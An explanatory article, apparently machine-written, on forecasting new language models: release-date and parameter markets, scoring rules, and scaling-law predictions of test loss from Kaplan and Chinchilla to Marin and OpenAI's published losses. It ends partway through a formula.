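# Forecasting the next large language models: release dates, parameter counts, test losses and benchmark scores

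## What do people try to forecast about the next language model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these programs into chatbots, coding assistants and other products, and they release new models every few months. Before each new model arrives, people inside and outside the companies try to forecast when it will come out, how big it will be, how well it will predict text it has never seen, and what it will score on standard tests. Some do this for a living, some for money, and many for fun. The terms they use come from the way developers build models.

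### How developers build and measure a model

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have two sizes, a total parameter count and a smaller active count.

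Developers set a model's parameters in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and a training program shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce it is the training compute. The second stage, post-training, is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out, though he grants that the line between the two can blur.

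To see how good a base model is, developers measure its test loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next token, on text it did not train on. This is easy to do by hand for a short text. Suppose a model meets three tokens in a row and had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.3 + ln 0.2) / 3 = (0.693 + 1.204 + 1.609) / 3 ≈ 1.17.

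Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 3.2, so on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers. No model can reach a loss of zero, which would mean perfect prediction, on real text because what people write is not fully predictable. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how large it is for his data.

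His data are a sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on this sample, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. That looks small for such a large difference in what the models can do, which is one reason people also want forecasts of measures closer to how the models are used.

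People use benchmarks to forecast what a model will be able to do. These are fixed sets of tasks on which anyone with access can score a model. A benchmark score reflects post-training as well as pretraining. OpenAI notes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly improves its abilities without improving its perplexity. So a forecaster could predict the loss correctly and still get the benchmark scores badly wrong.

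### One question of each kind

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for settling it. These criteria tend to be much longer than the question and account for most of the difficulty.

People try to forecast release dates. On Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, traders could buy contracts on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by various deadlines. Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* reproduces the rules for one of them. The general public had to have access by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on that day. An open beta or an open rolling waitlist counted as public access, but a closed beta did not. The product had to be named GPT-6 or be recognised as the successor to GPT-5 in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3, so a "GPT-5.5" would not count. The primary evidence was official information from OpenAI, with credible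 reporting as a check.

Manifold's question *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* stood at 87%. Only the first release of GPT-5 counts, not later variants or distillations, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The number must come from OpenAI or Microsoft, from one of their current or former executives, or from an employee who worked directly on the model. A journalist may report it if it clearly originates with such a person. The criteria don't specify whether to count a mixture-of-experts model's total or active parameters, though "trained with over 1 trillion parameters" most naturally means the total.

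Most questions about test loss have been about the best result by any developer's model on a public test set. In Metaculus' question on WikiText-103 (2021), a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, 26 forecasters had two months in early 2021 to predict the best perplexity that any model trained without extra data would reach on it by 14 February 2023. Their combined forecast was 15.5 and the result was 14.8, which correspond to losses of 2.74 and 2.69. These losses aren't comparable to OpenAI's 0.76, because researchers usually compute WikiText-103 perplexity per word rather than per token, and because predicting encyclopedia articles is different from predicting computer code.

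The benchmark example comes from Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders there were betting on which company's model would top the "Coding Average" table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly rewrite its problems so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. Kalshi settles the bets on the table as it stands at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions. It listed contracts for nine companies, all of which pay nothing if another company wins. That is a real possibility, because in August the fifth-place model belonged to Abacus.AI, which had no contract.

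### Who asks, and who answers

Developers have the most practical reason to forecast, because a large training run ties up expensive hardware and they want to know roughly what loss it will reach before committing. They also have the best information, from their own smaller runs, but publish little of it.

A few research groups outside the AI companies collect the measurements that other forecasters extrapolate. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit, publishes time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) summarises METR's chart, on which in 2023 GPT-4 managed programming tasks that take people about 4 minutes, and in 2025 GPT-5 managed tasks that take about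 3 hours.

Several platforms also collect forecasts. Metaculus takes them from anyone who signs up, without stakes, and combines them into a community prediction. The RAND Forecasting Initiative runs a similar site. Manifold is a market with play money. Polymarket and Kalshi are markets with real money, and KIOS's *2 young billionaires are behind the prediction market boom* (2026) puts their volume at billions of dollars a week. Kalshi emphasizes that it is supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and describes Polymarket as offshore and unregulated.

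On these markets, a contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 68 cents means a probability of roughly 68%. The figure is approximate because buyers and sellers quote different prices, as Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) points out in its guide to a Kalshi market on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. Traders had put more than $8.7 million into that market by mid-August. The GPT-6 release markets were much smaller. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, a tracker of Polymarket prices, shows about $16,000 of trading in a day across all ten deadlines. One person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved those prices, so they deserve less trust than market forecasts tend to get.

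The remaining source is surveys, in which someone asks a group of knowledgeable people for probabilities. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) contains predictions by the newsletter's writers and eight friends, each with a stated confidence. One was an 80% chance that the amount of text a leading model can take in at once would stay around a million tokens. Experts and traders sometimes disagree. In the LiveBench contest, Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, while 商傳媒 reported that the median answers from a panel of eight experts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

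### What a forecast looks like, and how to score one

Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. When Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) resolved Yes, its 393 forecasters put the probability at 99.9%. Metaculus forecasters at one point gave a 14% chance that an AI would pass 85% before 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

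Forecasters answer a question about a date or a quantity with a median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and an interval around it. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) was one of the busiest such questions on Metaculus, with about 1,200 forecasters. After it resolved in August 2025, a group of 15 forecasters gave a median of 6 May 2027 for the release of GPT-6, with an interval from 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028. Metaculus intervals run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the truth should fall outside them half the time, and readers who mistake them for near-certain bounds will underestimate the forecasters' accuracy.

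A series of yes-or-no questions with different deadlines gives the same kind of information as a median and interval. In mid-August 2026, Orrery showed GPT-6 at 11 cents for release by the end of August, 43 cents by the end of September and 84 cents by the end of December. By subtraction, traders gave a 32% chance to a release in September, 41% to one in the last quarter of the year and 16% to one after that.

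OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with access for paying users to follow "in the coming days", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rollout to Business and Pro customers began a day later, as reported by Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. That is enough to score the prices. The commonest measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

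Brier score = (probability − outcome)².

| Deadline | Price as a probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 30 September 2026 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 31 December 2026 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.026 |

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question always gives 0.25. The traders scored worse than 0.25 on the September deadline. Their average over the three bets was 0.12, which is better than 0.25, but one launch date settled all three, so the average is closer to one observation than to three.

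The distance is squared so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the score they should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If the score were the plain distance, a forecaster who believed 60% would do best to report 100%.

The main alternative is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Carlini uses it in an online quiz where people guess which tasks GPT-4 can solve, and notes that leaving every answer at 50% guarantees a score of 0.69. The September price of 43% scores 0.84. The test loss uses the same formula. In pretraining, a language model in effect makes trillions of forecasts, each scored immediately against the next token. People who forecast language models have only a few dozen questions, which take months or years to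 resolve, so it is very hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The usual check is calibration, whether events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time, but that also requires many questions.

### What makes a question answerable

Many questions that sound clear turn out to have no answer. The model's name can cause this problem, since developers choose names for marketing reasons and change their minds. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative posted *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, nobody could be sure that GPT-5 would have that name, so the question also counts a successor to GPT-4 under another name, but not a mere update such as a GPT-4.5. Under the Polymarket rules in Struct's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, a version name that appears on OpenAI's website by mistake or as placeholder text does not count unless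 the public can use the model.

A forecasting question needs to define "released" as carefully as it names the model. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* doesn't count anonymous test versions or previews for selected customers. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, a question about the announcement and one about public access could easily have had opposite answers if the deadline had been midnight on 3 September.

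Scoring a forecast also requires someone to publish the number, and for parameter counts this often doesn't happen. In RyanBeck (2022), *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, 70 forecasters answered a question that resolved as "Ambiguous". Losses are almost as hard to obtain, because leading companies treat them as trade secrets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no figures comparable to OpenAI's from any other company. Even if other companies published their losses, the numbers would not be comparable, because the score changes with the data set and with how a model splits text into tokens, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Using a public test set doesn't guarantee that a question will be resolved either. Metaculus annulled its question *What will be the best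 perplexity score by a language model* (2021), which used an old collection called the Penn Treebank, after 18 people had forecast it.

The answer to a question about size can depend on one word. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020) resolved Yes as early as March 2022. A related question that also required the model to be "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, stood at 15%.

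Benchmark scores look safer to forecast because developers are keen to publish them, but a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks and carries its notes from one step to the next. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a different harness that preserved the model's own reasoning between steps. A bet on whether GPT-6 would pass 90% could therefore have been settled either way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, which had run on the standard harness.

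Some published figures are rough estimates. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. A bet on whether the model would pass 10 hours can still be settled if its criteria specify METR's central estimate. The winner would have predicted that estimate, which is easier to check than the model's ability but isn't quite the same as it.

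Someone has to decide how a question resolves when its criteria don't settle the answer. For questions that no published number will ever settle, *Long list of AI questions* proposes a standing "resolution council" that would give its best estimate. Kalshi rules on its own disputes, while Polymarket sends them to holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they own. Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to such a vote. A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of these votes, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly a fifth of the disputes.

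## How does a developer predict a model's test loss before training it?

A developer can predict a large model's test loss by training much smaller models in the same way, fitting a formula to their losses, and extending it to the planned size. Researchers call this formula a scaling law. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute increase, along a curve that looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

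### Fitting the curve

The fitting is simple enough to do by hand. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that builds coding agents, gives results for four models it trained with a single recipe. The smallest used about 10²¹ FLOP and the others 1.1 × 10²², 1.6 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴. Magic measured their loss on private code in bits per byte, which is test loss expressed per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. The losses, in the same order, were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194.

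Suppose Magic had trained only the three smaller models and wanted to predict the largest. It would plot the three losses against compute and look for a curve of the form

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c.

C is the training compute, and the developer chooses a, b and c so that the curve passes as close as possible to the points. The constant c is an estimate of the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The other term is a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the loss and c by the same fraction. With compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the curve with a = 0.104, b = 0.108 and c = 0.142 passes through all three points, and each tenfold increase shrinks the gap by 22%. At the largest model's compute, the forecast loss is 0.189.

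The actual loss was 0.194, so this forecast is about 3% too low. Leaving out c and drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes would have given a worse forecast of 0.184. The 3% error in loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute, because the fitted curve reaches 0.194 with little more than a third of the compute that Magic used. Three points are also too few to estimate three constants with any confidence. Because Magic rounded its losses to three decimals, c could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.16.

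Three small models can be enough for everyday decisions, but developers use more to forecast an expensive run. To test each change to its training recipe, Magic trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at full size. It found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones.

### How to split the compute

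A developer can spend the same compute on a large model that reads little text or on a small model that reads a lot. In both cases the training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

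The rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, whose 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* made scaling laws a standard tool. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided that data and training time weren't limiting factors. Using ten times the compute, allocated optimally, multiplied the loss by about 0.89.

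These laws had no constant for the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends had to level off eventually, and they calculated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at roughly 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Magic has already trained its largest model with more compute than that.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many of the large models of the next two years fit this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

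Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were much too big for their compute. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute along their training curves. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and found the bottom of the resulting valley. And they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

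L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

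To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which was four times larger. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. People have since called the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far the training program moves the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually, so that it is close to its minimum when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of data. They could use a model's loss partway through a run to estimate how it does with less text, but the learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than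 it would have been in a run designed to stop there. This made short training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that most of the earlier models were very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation for most of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Leaving them out mainly distorts the count for small models. A table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that Kaplan's method misses 94% of the parameters of a 5-million-parameter model, but only 8% of those of a 900-million-parameter model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study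 using small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got close to Kaplan's answer. So the learning-rate schedule probably mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues thought, though their advice on model size was right.

### A worked example

Chinchilla itself makes a good test of the formula. With N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

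If the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the model will have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, for a predicted loss of about 1.86.

The same calculation gives a different result with the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The team, at Epoch AI, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They refitted the formula to these runs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

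| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The forecasts for Chinchilla differ by about 0.05, which is a large gap because ten times more compute lowers the loss by only 0.07 with the printed constants and 0.05 with the refitted ones. The two sets of constants disagree even more about how much compute a given loss would take. Reaching 1.85 with an even split takes 18 times Chinchilla's compute according to the printed constants, and about 6,500 times according to the refit. If the refit is right, no amount of compute can reach a loss of 1.80, because E is higher than that.

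Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. The Chinchilla paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The larger mistake was that the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper's error bars were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

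To check which constants are better, a developer can compare α times the parameter term with β times the data term. The two should be equal at the best split of compute, since otherwise moving some compute from one to the other would lower the loss. For Chinchilla, the printed constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that DeepMind should have used a smaller model and more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give 0.028 for both, which agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used, based on its other two methods.

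The advice on how to split compute has therefore held up better than the predicted losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice still held.

### Forecasts made before the result

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, the same curve as in the Magic example except that b itself is negative, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of the run's partial results. It also forecast a coding score by a similar method.

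OpenAI wrote that the fitted law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", and GPT-4's loss falls on the dotted line in its chart, but OpenAI didn't give the error as a number. It also published the forecast together with the result, so nobody outside the company could check that the forecast came first.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its forecasts before the results are in. For its Delphi models, it trained small models with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and used them to forecast the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with about 300 times more compute. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the small models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss.

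A percentage error in predicted loss is easier to judge when converted into compute. For a model like Chinchilla, lowering the loss by 0.2% takes 11% to 15% more compute, depending on whose constants one uses. Lowering it by 1% takes 1.7 to 2.1 times as much. An error of 0.2% is therefore excellent, while an error of 1% is equivalent to misjudging the training run's compute by about a factor of two.

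Delphi's 0.2% error may owe a little to luck. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs, including the largest. Marin's own forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, which is 0.6% to 0.9% for losses between 2 and 3. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, fitted to 81 small runs from the same project, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. The best method used a neural network to correct the Chinchilla formula's errors and missed by 0.009, but its designers worked with results that were already public, which is much easier than forecasting.

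The forecast's accuracy also depends on how large the small models are. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a test on the Delphi models in which the fit from compute to loss became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were left out.

The loss of mixture-of-experts models seems to be predictable too, although there are only a few public cases. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters. David Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the final loss was within 1% of this forecast.

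Marin then attempted a much larger model, with 535 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the team first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the final run's compute. They fitted loss against compute to forecast the large model's loss. The small models also had abnormal gradients, a warning sign of unstable training, so the team changed the recipe to prevent instability.

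Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced in September that the team had published its forecast for the final loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. A couple of weeks into the run, David Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date in the announcement.

### How much the fit matters

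A few successful forecasts can't show how often the method fails, particularly since developers have little reason to publish the ones that failed. Researchers can test it more systematically by holding out the larger models in an existing dataset and predicting their losses from those of the smaller ones.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to the 221 Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the losses of the larger models. A power law was off by 1.3% on average, and a formula that allows the trend to bend was off by 0.8%. Those predictions are reasonably good, but the largest models in the dataset are only about four times the size of the largest ones used for the fit, and developers usually want to extrapolate much further.

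In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including Delphi and the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's training compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the best dataset and 146 in the worst.

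Some of this comes from the software that searches for the best constants. The standard search produced a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But a perfect search wouldn't solve the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. They recommend that forecasters report the range of all the near-best fits instead of a single curve.

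These results are compatible with Delphi's success, because loss curves are so flat at high compute that a small range of losses corresponds to a very wide range of compute. A developer can therefore predict the loss of a planned run much more accurately than the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

The accuracy of the forecast also depends on which small runs the developer trains, and leaving some out to save money may make it worse. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one in which the effects of parameters and data interact. When both were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and token counts, they were about equally accurate on distant high-compute runs. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the new formula's.

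### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model trains on each piece of text only once. A developer with a limited supply of good text may have to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula also implies that a larger model always has a lower loss on the same data, but a model that is much too large for its data can start to memorise it and get worse on new text.

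*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula for predicting loss when training data is repeated. The paper fitted the formula's constants to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then tested it on models with up to 600 million parameters, trained for up to 64 passes through the data. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit. An 8% error is too large to be useful for forecasting a frontier model's loss, since ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss by less than 4%. The paper calls the result a clean transfer, which it may be for such a wide range of conditions.

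*InfoLaw* (2026) reports much smaller errors for a formula that accounts for both text quality and repetition. When tested on text mixtures and model sizes that were not used to fit it, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the formula had an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. If this accuracy holds for larger models, repetition will not be a major obstacle to forecasting, but the models developers most want to predict have far more than 7 billion parameters.

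### What breaks a prediction

A scaling law describes models built in a particular way. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that fits usually require models that differ only in their size and amount of training data. This is awkward for developers, who also want to improve each new model by changing other things.

**Data.** Different training text gives a different curve. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and computer code and got nearly the same advice about how to split compute, but the loss depends on how predictable the text is. The order of the text can matter too. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) explains that the training loss of Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model suddenly shifted because of how the team had shuffled its data. A different shuffling method fixed it. Developers also change the mixture of text on purpose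 during a run. The loss chart in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks two such changes, and a forecast of the final loss has to allow for them.

**Architecture.** Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape, such as whether it is deep or wide, had little effect on loss within broad limits. But small differences in loss can change the conclusions drawn from a scaling law. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues fitted scaling laws to over 4,000 checkpoints from models of many shapes, and showed that the choice of shapes affects recommendations based on the fitted law. A larger change, like the move from dense to mixture-of-experts models, needs a new set of small runs. Hall puts the theoretical gain from Marin's switch to mixture-of-experts at 6.7 times, so the curve fitted to dense models would have predicted far too high a loss.

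**Learning rate.** The best learning rate depends on the size of the run. If a developer uses a rate that suits the small models but not the large one, the large model's loss will be higher than the curve predicts. Marin's recipe therefore includes a rule for setting the learning rate. In Delphi, the rate halves with each tenfold increase in training tokens. Dial's rule for the 535-billion-parameter model is similar but also depends on the model's width. The learning-rate schedule must also match the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

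**Tokenizer.** Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.94 with tokens that average 4.3 characters. If the developer switches to tokens that average 5 characters and the model predicts the text as well as before, its loss rises to 1.94 × 5/4.3 ≈ 2.26. Bits per byte avoids this problem, which is why Magic used it to compare its models with other companies'. Zvi raises the same concern about the loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

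Nobody can measure the **irreducible loss**, the level at which the curve flattens out, even if the recipe stays the same. Developers can only infer it from how the curve bends, and small models show very little of the bend. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent has a larger effect the further the forecast goes beyond the small runs, and that the estimate of the irreducible loss depends on the estimates of the other constants, so an error in one can hide an error in another.

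Leaving out the irreducible loss can make a forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* shows this with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. A power law without this constant predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model on LAMBADA, a set of passages that test whether a model can guess the last word. Adding the constant cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6%, which is still large.

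For big models, most of the predicted loss is the constant E. It makes up 87% of Chinchilla's predicted loss with the original constants and 92% with the refitted ones. Further scaling could remove at most 0.25 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the standard error of E at 0.03.

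## Can outsiders forecast the test loss of the next model?

Outsiders can't forecast a loss the way Marin does, because they have no small training runs made with the developer's recipe. They can instead collect the losses of a developer's past models, plot them against time and extend the trend. The leading companies kept their losses secret, so this was impossible until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published figures for 13 models.

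### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measured all its base models from GPT-3.5 onward on the same held-out sample of its own code, which is the test its researchers rely on most. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general abilities.

Pachocki's essay gives a few of the values in words and the rest in a chart. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, used several more in a reply on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists them. The rough value for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Microsoft, which tested its own model on OpenAI's code, got 0.819, and said Sol's value was roughly similar.

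| Model | Released | Test loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | late 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | roughly 0.82 |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | 2026 | about 0.76 |

The loss changed little for most of this period. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all came within 0.01 of GPT-4. OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model or a close relative, since their losses are so similar. o3 was nevertheless far more capable than GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, but on Zvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level in December 2025.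 Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5.

Pachocki doesn't name the model with a loss of 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses from the chart's labels that the model is GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shares its pretraining. Zvi sees a further gap on the chart between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model. If the 0.76 belongs to GPT-6.2, OpenAI already has a slightly better model.

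### The bend in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's essay appeared, METR published an analysis of the series. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a point. If T is the date where they meet, t is any other date in years, and L(T) is the loss at the meeting point, the fit is

L(t) = L(T) − 0.022·(t − T) before T,

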